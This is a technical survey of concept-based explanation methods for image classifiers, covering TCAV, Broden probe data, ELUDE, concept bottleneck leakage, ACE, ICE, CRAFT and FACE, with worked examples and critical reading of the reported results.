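If 25 independent cues are each right 65% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 94% of the time. A concept like "bathroom", which can be recognised from many cues together, can therefore be easier to recognise than any single object in the room.

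The comparison also favours the classes, because the network learned its scenes from about 1.8 million photographs, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A low score may reflect the shortage of examples more than any difficulty the network has in recognising the concept. But there is still no good evidence that the network can recognise a screen door, which is reason enough to distrust an explanation that relies on that concept.

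### Hiding the concept

Tokas and colleagues tested whether explanations from Broden agree with what happens when the concept is removed from the picture. They trained three networks to recognise 20 classes in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs. For each class and each of 103 Broden concepts, they covered the concept with black in about 100 images and measured how much the probability of the class fell. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking of these falls and the ranking of the TCAV scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

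With concept images from Broden, TCAV's correlations were 0.030, 0.085 and 0.117 for the three networks. On the CelebA portraits, where the concept images came from the networks' own training set, they were between 0.19 and 0.32. This fits the idea that concept images help more when they match the training data, though faces differ from everyday scenes in other ways. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models showed a similar pattern on COCO-Stuff. They reached at most 0.06 with directions learned from Broden's images, and between 0.16 and 0.21 with concepts taken from the text encoder of a vision-language model.

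The reference scores favour Hide and Seek, the method that Tokas and colleagues propose, because they are computed in a similar way, by hiding the concept and measuring the fall in probability. Even so, Hide and Seek's correlation with them was only 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO-Stuff, which suggests that the reference scores are noisy. The noise may arise because a separate program had to find the concepts in the images, black patches are unusual in photographs, and covering a bed usually covers its pillows too. TCAV's low correlations are therefore weak evidence against it.

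Tokas and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran a test that does not use masking as its reference. They added a block, coloured by class, to a growing share of the training images. The more images have the block, the less a network needs the real content, so the scores for real concepts should shrink. Hide and Seek's scores followed this pattern closely, with correlations of 0.82 on COCO-Stuff and 0.85 on CelebA. TCAV's did not (−0.42 and 0.27, neither statistically significant).

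This is fairer, but it checks only the average size of the scores, so a method could pass while ranking the concepts wrongly. It also suits TCAV poorly, because a TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity and so may not shrink when the concept matters less.

### How many concepts a person can use

Even when the images match and the concepts are easy to learn, the explanation can be hard to read. One of the regression explanations for "bedroom" has 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee table" and +1.3 for "sky".

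Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 people from an online work platform could use concept lists. Participants saw a photograph, ticked the concepts in it, watched the scores of four possible scenes change, and then guessed which scene the network had chosen. For example, "golf course" starts at 3.71, and grass adds 2.61 and sky 1.85, so a picture with only those two concepts scores 8.17. Instead of concepts, some participants saw ten example photographs for each scene.

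| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. The study used only photographs for which correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so people fell about a third short of a perfect score because they overlooked concepts or ticked wrong ones. In practice, the explanations would also fail on the photographs the study left out, where even correct ticks don't lead to the network's answer.

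The lead of 4.8 percentage points over the example photographs could easily be due to chance. With 25 people in each group and the reported spread of results, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Chiaburu and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in their study of wild bees. People got 8.24 of 10 species right on average when they saw the network's suggestion with a CoProNN explanation, and 8.05 when they saw the suggestion alone.

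When Ramaswamy and colleagues let people choose between lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. They therefore set an upper limit of 32. The participants clearly preferred short lists, but the exact limit depends partly on which lengths they could choose from. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, and the recognition task did not go beyond 32. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

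### What the remedies cost

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training images, concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and fewer than 32 concepts.

Matched images take a lot of work because someone has to label them. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* avoids this for simple properties by taking concept images from the validation set. For "red", these could be the 100 images with the strongest red channel. There is no similar shortcut for "headboard". A vision-language model could supply the labels, but Schmalwasser and colleagues warn about its consistent mistakes. Random errors can cancel out, but if the model always reports sky and clouds together, the explanation method would learn them as one concept. Concept images can also be generated, but someone has to specify what they should show, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that their method struggles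 if the chosen concepts don't distinguish the classes.

A probe dataset that matches the training images also preserves their coincidences, such as beds that nearly always come with pillows. It lacks the photographs of pillows without beds that would separate the two concepts. A probe dataset therefore has to resemble the training images closely enough for the network to behave normally, while still breaking the links between concepts that matter for the explanation.

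Keeping only learnable concepts would remove all five concepts from the explanations of "bathroom" and "kitchen" without replacing them. The rule would also exclude rare concepts with too few examples in the probe dataset, even if the network recognises them.

Readers spend about 29 seconds less per photograph on a list of 8 concepts than on a list of 32. But explanations with more concepts reproduced the network's predictions more often, so shortening the list to save time leaves more of the classifier unexplained.

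## How much of a classifier labelled concepts leave unexplained

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the completeness score described at the beginning, which is the share of a classifier's accuracy beyond guessing that its concepts alone can recover. The score requires a direction in feature space for each concept and is calculated in three steps.

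1. At each position in the image, take the dot product of the activations with each concept's direction. Set results below a threshold to zero and rescale the position's list of scores to length 1.
2. Train a small network g to turn the scores from all positions back into a full set of activations.
3. Feed these activations into the classifier's upper layers h, which stay unchanged, and count how often the top class is the true one.

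With v for the concept scores and a for the accuracy of guessing, the formula is

completeness = (P[h(g(v)) gives the true class] − a) / (P[the classifier gives the true class] − a)

The numerator uses the best g found by training. Keeping h makes the result specific to the classifier in question, and only g needs training.

The formula measures both accuracies against the true labels, so it doesn't show whether the concepts lead to the same answers as the classifier. Concept scores that equalled the scene classifier's accuracy of 53.3% would have a completeness of 1, even if they were right on different photographs. In the worst case, the two would agree on only 6.6% of photographs. This is unlikely, because the scores come from the classifier's own activations, but explaining the classifier's mistakes doesn't increase completeness.

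Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define incompleteness as the typical distance (the root mean square) between the classifier's class scores and the best reconstruction that any function could make from the concept scores. The concepts are complete when this distance is zero.

If any function is allowed, a single concept score that is slightly different for every photograph in a finite collection would be enough to reproduce the classifier's outputs, since the function could look up the right output for each score. In practice, one has to be able to train the function and then test it on new images.

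Kůr and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in a class score when a layer's activations are rebuilt from the concept scores. If the typical rebuilding error is r and the class score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights w, the typical error in the class score is at most r times the length of w. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit, because most of the rebuilding error lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. Kůr and colleagues stress that the limit holds whether or not the concepts mean anything to people.

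Both measures use graded scores computed from the activations, and these scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. High completeness for "bed", "lamp" and "pillow" directions therefore doesn't show that knowing which of these objects a photograph contains would be enough to predict the classifier's output.

### ELUDE: labels first, then a few directions

*ELUDE* starts from human annotations of the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to a ResNet18 trained on 365 scene categories, using the ADE20K part of Broden.

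First, they ran the 19,733 photographs through the network and recorded the class it predicted for each. They then represented each photograph as a list of 112 zeros and ones, one for each object or part that occurs in at least 150 of the photographs used for fitting, and fitted a linear rule that predicts the network's predicted class from this list. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, which keeps the rule short.

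Next, they froze this rule and added a second one that uses the network's feature vector. The class scores become

scores = W·a + V·(U·f)

Here a is the list of labels, f the feature vector and W the frozen weights. U condenses the 512 entries of f into r numbers, and V converts those into contributions to the class scores. The rank r is the number of added directions. The rules are fitted one after the other because the best joint fit would copy the network's own last layer and ignore the labels.

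They took the success rate of a retrained last layer, described earlier, as the attainable maximum on ADE20K.

They began with an easy version of the task, grouping the scenes into indoor and outdoor. Labels alone matched 95.7% of the network's outputs, where the maximum was 97.7%, and the rule needed only six concepts:

| Evidence for | Concepts, with their weights in the rule |
|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | sky (2.14), tree (1.44), building (0.87) |
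| Indoor scenes | floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32), ceiling (−0.61) |

Ignoring a constant, a bedroom with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52. If the sky shows through the window, the score rises to −1.38, which still indicates an indoor scene.

With 16 groups of scenes, such as "home/hotel" and "workplace", 29 labelled concepts matched 46.2% of the network's predictions, out of a possible 78.0%. Adding four directions raised the match above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%. The labels alone recovered 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" predictions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven of the groups.

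The layer has 512 units, but the weights for 16 classes can't have a rank above 16. The added part, with eight directions, is therefore about half the size of a complete linear classifier for this task.

For all 365 scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues switched to the 660 Broden concepts that Zhou and colleagues had used for IBD. The labels and 32 directions together matched over 65% of the predictions, and 64 directions brought this above 70%. The maximum is roughly the 75.7% that the retrained layer reached in the comparison of probe datasets. Of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times, 46 were never predicted from the labels alone, including "berth" and "arcade". The labels alone worked well for eight, including "bedroom", "kitchen" and "street", which have typical furniture or objects that Broden lists.

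IBD also has a residual for what the concepts leave unexplained, but it is a separate vector for each class. ELUDE's directions are shared by all classes, so a person has fewer of them to inspect. They also carry over to related tasks to some extent. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the network into 14 smaller classifiers, each for one scene group, and the directions found for the 16 groups helped to explain these classifiers much better than random directions did.

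### What the remainder could be

At least four things could be missing from an explanation by labels:

- The list lacks a word for something the network uses.
- The labels record only whether a concept is present, while the network responds to how much of it there is, where it is or what it looks like.
- The probe images differ from the images the network learned from.
- The network uses a feature for which people have no word.

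The attainable maximum helps separate the effect of the images from other causes. With 16 groups, the retrained layer could use all the network's features and still missed 22.0% of the predictions, so the choice of labels cannot explain those misses. The images may have been too few or too unlike the training photographs. For the 365 scenes, this is the only possible explanation, because the network's own last layer is a linear rule that matches every prediction. For the 16 groups it is less certain, because a linear layer may not be able to reproduce the grouping exactly.

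The remaining gap of 31.8 percentage points, from 46.2% to 78.0%, concerns the labels, but some of it probably comes from the fitting. The rule never predicted the group "mountains/desert/sky", even though "mountain" was one of the concepts with a weight for it, so it made too little use of the labels it had. A rule fitted to few photographs of a group, with a penalty on every weight, will favour the common groups.

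Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the photographs that scored highest and lowest on each added direction to see which words might be missing. When they added four directions, one had castle-like buildings at one end and another had people eating. Elsewhere they found bowling alleys, shop windows and golf courses. They suggest labelling such things and adding them to the list, which should reduce the number of directions needed. That would be a good test of the missing-word explanation, but finding castles among the top photographs is much weaker evidence for it.

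One reason is that the directions are not unique. Multiplying U by any invertible r-by-r matrix M, and V by its inverse, leaves V·U and therefore every prediction unchanged, but can change which photographs lie at the ends of each direction. The fit determines only the space that the four directions span, and "castles" describes one axis that training happened to produce.

Castles, bowling alleys and golf courses are also among the 365 scenes the network learned to recognise, so a direction that separates them may reflect the network's answer more than a clue it used to get there. This is clearer in the bird classifiers below, whose added directions had particular species at their ends, such as the scissor-tailed flycatcher and the rock wren. Predictions from the labels alone had never included these species.

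Heatmaps hint at the second explanation, that present-or-absent labels are too coarse. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map, to compare heatmaps for the whole network and for the added part. For 21 of the 29 labelled objects, the added part's heatmap overlapped the object less. The exceptions were mostly backgrounds such as walls, sky, floors and ceilings. Perhaps the network uses the amount of sky or the kind of wall, which yes-or-no labels leave out. But a heatmap shows only location, so the added part could be responding to something unlabelled on the wall. Since ADE20K includes object outlines, one could replace each yes or no with the share of the picture that the object covers and see how much of the gap closes.

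### Concept bottleneck models

Labelled concepts should fully explain a concept bottleneck model, because it predicts the class only from its predictions of those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models are about as accurate as standard networks. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one of them, trained on the CUB bird photographs with 112 concepts, in the same way as the scene classifier. The labels matched 29.4% of its outputs, compared with 26.6% for a standard network trained on the same birds. With about 1,160 test photographs, this 2.8-point difference could well be due to chance.

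The bottleneck model needed only eight added directions to match over 80% of the outputs, while the standard network needed 32. Still, the explanation and the model shared only about two of the ten concepts with the largest weights for each species.

One interpretation is that the model's concept predictions contain more information than the concepts themselves. The model passes on a number for "orange bill", and small differences in that number can give the last layer information about other features of the bird. Researchers call this leakage. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite an observation by the model's creators that accuracy drops significantly when these numbers are close to yes-or-no values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports, using heatmap-like methods, that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Passing on only yes or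 no prevents much of the leakage, but accuracy then depends on how good the concept list is, a limit that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as fundamental.

But 29.4% is a poor estimate of how much information leaks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that in the version of CUB prepared for these models, each species has its own profile of the 112 concepts. The labels therefore determine the species, so a rule based on them could always name the right species, and it would match the model whenever the model was right. If Ramaswamy and colleagues used these profiles, the labels contained all the information needed to identify the species, and the low figure must come largely from fitting a short linear rule to about 17 photographs per species. If they used the labels of individual photographs,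 annotators' mistakes would also lower the figure.

Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiment shows more directly how much accuracy a model can lose when concepts are missing. He kept 22 of the 112 concepts. A bottleneck model designed to avoid leakage reached an accuracy of 47.6%, while one with 500 extra learned numbers reached 73.3%. Both recognised the 22 concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is desirable, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a partial explanation is still useful. He adds that the two models gave their largest weights to nearly the same concepts, sharing 4.31 of the top five for each species on average. However, that comparison leaves out most of the 500 extra numbers, whose many smaller weights together account for much of the 25.7-point gain, and the gain is still unexplained.

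### An experiment with a known gap

In photographs, nobody knows beforehand which concept is missing from a concept list. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using drawings of robots whose type depends on their body parts under a rule they wrote. Feet can be pointy or flat, with five variants of each. The training pictures contained only six of the ten variants, and the concept list named those six instead of "pointy" and "flat". In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had feet that matched nothing on the list.

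They then replaced every concept prediction with its true value. The model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With the right list of concepts, it classified 93% and 91% correctly. Since the pictures and the rule were the same, the 14-point difference on unfamiliar feet came from the list.

Three other designs, which let information from the picture bypass the concepts, also failed to beat an ordinary network on the incomplete list. In one of them, a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet read the foot shape from the model's internal numbers with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model's internal numbers contained the foot shape, but training on familiar feet was not enough to use that information reliably.

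Skirzyński and colleagues also tested for leakage by rounding each of the model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding corrects no wrong predictions and removes only the gradations between yes and no, so a fall in accuracy means that the last layer was relying on those gradations. Models trained on concepts that a program had chosen or labelled lost about as much accuracy from rounding as from having their concepts corrected. In one case, correcting all the concepts lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

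This test also works on real photographs, because it doesn't require knowing the true rule. It shows that the yes-or-no answers lose information, but not whether that information is the size of an object, an object missing from the list or something without a name. Adding a candidate word to the list and measuring again can show whether a missing object is the cause. No comparable test exists for a feature without a name, because failing to find a word for a direction may only mean that the direction mixes several ordinary concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw such mixtures when they allowed too few directions, and some of the mixtures separated into recognisable things when they allowed more.

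## Concepts discovered from the network's own activations

Ramaswamy and colleagues found castles, shop windows and bowling alleys only when they searched for what their labelled concepts had left unexplained. Model-centred methods search the network's activations for concepts from the start.

### ACE: clusters of image segments

TCAV needs someone to choose example pictures of each concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) replaced these pictures with pieces of the photographs that the network classifies. Their method, ACE, explains one class at a time. They tested it on Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

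1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A fast program does the cutting by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments tend to contain objects, medium ones parts of objects, and small ones textures or colours.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size the network expects, fill the area around it with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
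3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres in feature space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
4. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept pictures and compute its TCAV score for the class.

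The third step assumes that segments with similar activations also look similar to people, which earlier research had found to be roughly true of late layers. The fourth step discards most of the segments, keeping at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of the 50 × 145 = 7,250 taken from the 50 photographs.

For "police van", the tyres and the police logo were important, while the asphalt formed a cluster but had little importance. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they examined, so the network had probably learned this association from its data. The method found the jersey concept without anyone having to propose it beforehand, which is its main advantage over TCAV with hand-picked concepts.

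Segmenting the images also helps separate concepts that occur together, such as beds and pillows. If a bed and its pillows fall into different segments, they can form separate clusters even if they appear together in every photograph. However, the network then has to process enlarged segments on a grey background, which look very different from its training images.

To check the importance scores, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images, assigned their segments to the discovered concepts, and added or removed concepts in order of importance, with random order as a baseline. Adding only the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

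They also pasted segments of the top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including "zebra", the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. For more than half the classes it got over 40% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network can apparently recognise some classes without the usual arrangement of their parts. These tests support the concepts as a group, but they don't show that each cluster contains a single thing.

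Ghorbani and colleagues found some clusters that made little sense, though none ranked among the top five for any class. Wavy, calm and shiny water also formed three separate concepts. They left open whether the network treats the three differently or the clustering split one concept.

### One equation for several methods

A segment in ACE belongs to one cluster or to none, so a segment that shows both a wheel and a door has to count as one or the other. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this as one of several possible restrictions on the same problem, which they write as

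A ≈ UVᵀ

A is a table of activations with one row per image patch and one column per unit. The task is to choose matrices U and V so that the product UVᵀ is as close as possible to A. Each column of V is a concept, a vector in feature space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains.

Take a layer with three units and three patches. The first patch shows a wheel and has the activations (2, 0, 1). The second shows a door and has (0, 3, 0), and the third shows both and has (2, 3, 1). Two concepts are enough to rebuild all three:

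- wheel = (2, 0, 1) and door = (0, 1, 0)
- first patch = 1 × wheel + 0 × door
- second patch = 0 × wheel + 3 × door
- third patch = 1 × wheel + 3 × door

The rows of U are therefore (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). Whether a method finds this solution depends on the restrictions it puts on U and V.

K-means, the algorithm in ACE, requires each row of U to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two clusters, its best solution here puts the wheel patch in one cluster and the other two patches in the second, which has its centre at (1, 3, 0.5). It therefore rebuilds the door patch and the mixed patch identically, each with half a wheel.

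Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any weights but requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another. It rebuilds the three patches exactly from the directions (0.44, 0.87, 0.22) and (0.78, −0.49, 0.39). The first mixes a bit of everything, and the second is roughly "wheel minus door". The door patch has a weight of −1.48 on the second direction, and a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret.

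Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in U and V to be zero or more. Concepts can then only add to one another, so they tend to correspond to parts. In this example, NMF finds the wheel and the door. NMF also needs non-negative activations, which the ReLU guarantees.

The example separates the wheel and door concepts cleanly because one patch shows only the wheel and another only the door. Without the door patch, the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 1) would rebuild the remaining two patches equally well, and the second concept would be "door with wheel". An NMF dictionary is generally not unique.

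Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Rebuilding error | Share of zeros in U | Distance from the nearest real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.29 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.29 |

By a theorem in linear algebra, no method with the same number of concepts can have a lower rebuilding error than PCA on the data PCA was fitted to. Forbidding negative numbers, as NMF does, raises the error only slightly above this minimum and makes almost half of the weights zero. A patch with many zero weights is easier to describe because it contains only a few concepts. The methods ranked in the same order on both measures for the other two networks.

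All three errors are still large. If the error is, as usual, the length of the difference divided by the length of the original activations, even PCA's reconstruction is off by more than half that length. K-means has exactly one nonzero weight in each row, so its result implies about 20 concepts per class. Twenty vectors leave much of the last layer's activations unexplained, though some of what they miss may not matter for the class score.

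### ICE: graded amounts and exact weights

ACE discards most segments and replaces the rest with their cluster centres, and it provides no way to reconstruct the network's prediction from the concepts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a modified version of ACE that makes it possible to measure how much information is lost.

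ICE needs no segmentation. Each row of A holds the activations at one position in the last convolutional layer, and the rows cover all positions in all training images of a class. NMF finds the concepts and the amount of each at every position, so the amounts also give a heatmap of each concept over an image. A person judges what a concept is by looking at the images in which it is strongest, with the regions of high values highlighted.

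In a network that averages its last activation maps and then applies a single linear layer, the class score splits up exactly:

score = ū₁(v₁ · w) + ū₂(v₂ · w) + … + remainder + constant

Here ū is the average amount of a concept over all positions, v is the concept's vector and w holds the class weights. The remainder is the contribution to the score from the part of A that NMF did not reconstruct. The sum has the same form as IBD's, but its concepts come from the activations instead of from Broden.

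Suppose the class "garbage truck" has the weights w = (1, 0.5, 0) in the three-unit layer. Increasing the amount of "wheel" by 1 then adds 2 to the class score, and increasing the amount of "door" by 1 adds 0.5. For the patch that shows both, the wheel contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the door 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The total of 3.5 equals the score computed directly from the patch's activations, (2, 3, 1).

A concept's importance, v · w, is the same for every image only in the last layer, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using that layer. For other layers, they average the slope of the score along the concept. This is similar to TCAV, except that they keep the size of each slope as well as its sign.

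They tested how well the rebuilt activations reproduce the network's predictions, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the 200 bird species of CUB. PCA did best and k-means did worst. NMF was close behind PCA, but the gap grew with the number of concepts. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the network with the NMF or PCA version lowered accuracy by 2–5%. That loss is small, but the test was lenient because each image had only five candidate classes.

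PCA is therefore more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues prefer NMF because people in their experiment could match highlighted regions to its concepts far more reliably.

### CRAFT: crops, earlier layers and concept heatmaps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but each row of its matrix comes from a random crop of an image. The crop is enlarged to full size, and its activations are averaged over all positions. Networks are often trained on crops, so these should disturb the activations less than segments on a grey background do.

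Fel, Picard and colleagues justify the change by arguing that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This doesn't follow from how ICE works, because its rows do not record their position in the image, so two patches of grass with the same activations would give identical rows. The more certain difference is that a row in CRAFT summarises a whole crop, while a row in ICE describes one small square of the map.

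ACE uses photographs that people labelled as belonging to the class, whereas CRAFT uses those that the network assigned to it, correctly or not. Images of other objects that the network mistakes for garbage trucks can therefore influence the concepts CRAFT finds for that class.

The method extracts 25 concepts for each class. Those that Fel, Picard and colleagues show for a ResNet-50 are mostly recognisable:

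| Class | Concepts, as they named them |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | dumpster, truck door, two-wheeler |
| Church | vault, cross, stained glass |
| English springer (a dog breed) | eyes, nose, fluffy ears |
| Chain saw | engine, saw blade, human head, vegetation, jeans, tree trunk |

A human-labelled concept list for "chain saw" might well have left out heads and jeans, because they belong to the people holding the saws and are not parts of the saw.

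As a check, the team ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" were then mainly groups of crops with similar colours, so the recognisable parts found with the trained network depend on what it learned and don't come from NMF alone.

#### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

Some concepts in the last layer mix several features. Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute this to training, which requires a classifier to group all the images of a class together by the last layer and can merge different features of the class along the way. Earlier layers may still keep these features separate.

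When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest, records their activations in an earlier layer, and applies NMF again to split the concept into several sub-concepts. This step can be repeated until the sub-concepts are clear. The CRAFT paper illustrates it with a concept from the class "parachute". When people saw a crop alongside images of the concept and images of the sub-concept, they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about three quarters of the time. This result doesn't show that the network itself uses the finer division, since its later layers may treat all the sub-concepts alike.

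#### Finding a concept in a photograph

For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative amounts u that best reconstruct the photograph's activations. Drawing a heatmap requires knowing how these amounts change with the pixels, which is not obvious because the amounts come from a search rather than a formula.

The solution is to differentiate the conditions that the best amounts satisfy. For the concepts whose amounts are above zero, the rebuilding error has to be at right angles to their vectors, since otherwise changing the amounts would reduce the error further. Writing V₊ for these vectors, this gives

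u₊ = (V₊ᵀV₊)⁻¹V₊ᵀa

As long as a small change in the activations a does not switch any concept on or off, u₊ follows this formula, and the slope of u₊ with respect to a is the matrix in front of a. For the wheel and the door, the amounts are (2a₁ + a₃)/5 and a₂, so if the first unit's activation rises by 0.5, the amount of "wheel" rises by 0.2. Ordinary heatmap methods can then trace the amount of each concept separately from the activations back to the pixels.

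Fel, Picard and colleagues apply CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. The method splits the evidence into the concepts "dirt", which often appears in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people may wear when they shovel snow. The researchers suggest that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants.

This is plausible, but CRAFT could hardly have given a very different explanation. Its dictionary comes from images that the network classified as shovels, and it has to express any photograph in terms of these 25 concepts. It will therefore match an astronaut's suit to something in the shovel pictures, even if the resemblance is poor. The rebuilding error for this photograph would show how good the match is.

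### Scoring the importance of a concept

A discovered concept, like a labelled one, can be present in the activations without affecting the predicted class, so its importance has to be calculated separately. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of a St Bernard.

ACE uses the TCAV score, which ignores the size of an effect, so "wheel" and "door" in the example with w = (1, 0.5, 0) would both get the maximum score of 1.

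CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, a statistical measure of how much each input of a model affects its output. It multiplies each amount in u by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the class score varies. The index of a concept is the share of this variation that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were held fixed. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

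If the score is a plain sum, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, because a contribution c times a random multiplier has a variance of c²/12. For the mixed patch, "wheel" has an index of 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64 and "door" has 0.36. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 2 has the same index as one that raises it by 2.

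Fel, Picard and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on 100,000 ImageNet images by removing concepts in the order of importance each gave. The class score fell faster with the Sobol order, and it rose faster when they added concepts back. The same was true when the concepts came from PCA or two other methods instead of NMF.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, ranking concepts by their contribution to the class score, u × (v · w), gives the optimal order for removing them. The score there is the sum of these contributions, so removing the largest first lowers it fastest. Several standard methods rank concepts this way, including occlusion, which sets each concept to zero and measures the fall in the score.

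The slope alone is not enough to rank concepts by their contribution. If a patch contained 5 units of "door" and 1 of "wheel", the door would contribute 2.5 and the wheel 2, but ranking by slope would still put the wheel first (2 against 0.5). Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that importance scores were generally more faithful in later layers, so the scores for CRAFT's sub-concepts, which come from earlier layers, may be less faithful.

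Contributions can also be computed for each image separately. For "lemon", Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects was the most important in a few, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. An average over the whole class would have hidden this weak strategy. The same concepts helped to explain why the network mistook an orange for a lemon, because of its peel, and part of a cathedral roof for a lemon, because of its wedge shape.

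### FACE: keeping the prediction

ACE, ICE and CRAFT use the class score only after finding their concepts. NMF minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations, but a small error can still change the prediction.

If two units have activations (10, 1) and class weights (0, 5), the class score is 5. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations as (10, 0) has an error of 1, but the score drops to 0. Another that reconstructs them as (7, 1) has an error of 3 but keeps the score at 5. NMF would select the first dictionary because its reconstruction error is lower.

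Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens in practice. They selected images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and ran the rebuilt activations through its last layer. With CRAFT's dictionary, only 40% of the images of trains still received the right class. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

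The first term is the rebuilding error. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all classes, where p is the class probability computed from the real activations and q is the one computed from the rebuilt activations. It is zero if p and q agree and grows as they diverge, and λ sets its weight. With this penalty, all the tested classes kept 100% accuracy.

The next table shows their results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. Insertion measures how quickly accuracy returns when the most important concepts are added to an empty representation, and deletion measures how quickly it falls when they are removed. Higher scores are better for both.

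| Method | Rebuilding error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

Bhusal and colleagues emphasize that ICE reconstructs the activations best but preserves the predictions worst. FACE had the lowest KL divergence and the highest insertion and deletion scores in all six combinations of network and dataset.

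FACE does not always improve much on CRAFT's KL divergence. Bhusal and colleagues cite a theorem that uses this divergence to limit how far the class probabilities can move. Their absolute changes, added up over all classes, come to at most √(2 · KL), and at most half of this can pass from one set of classes to another. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the limit is about 33% with FACE and 35% with CRAFT. On the CelebA portraits, it is 10% with FACE and 23% with CRAFT. Typical changes may be smaller.

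The deletion scores also need careful interpretation. Bhusal and colleagues report that importance is more concentrated in FACE's dictionaries, where a few concepts account for most of the prediction. In an extreme case, one vector could represent whatever separates rabbits from everything else. Removing it would immediately destroy the prediction and give a very high deletion score, but a concept that amounts to "rabbit" doesn't explain why the network predicted "rabbit". A penalty that rewards agreement with the predictions might push a dictionary toward such concepts.

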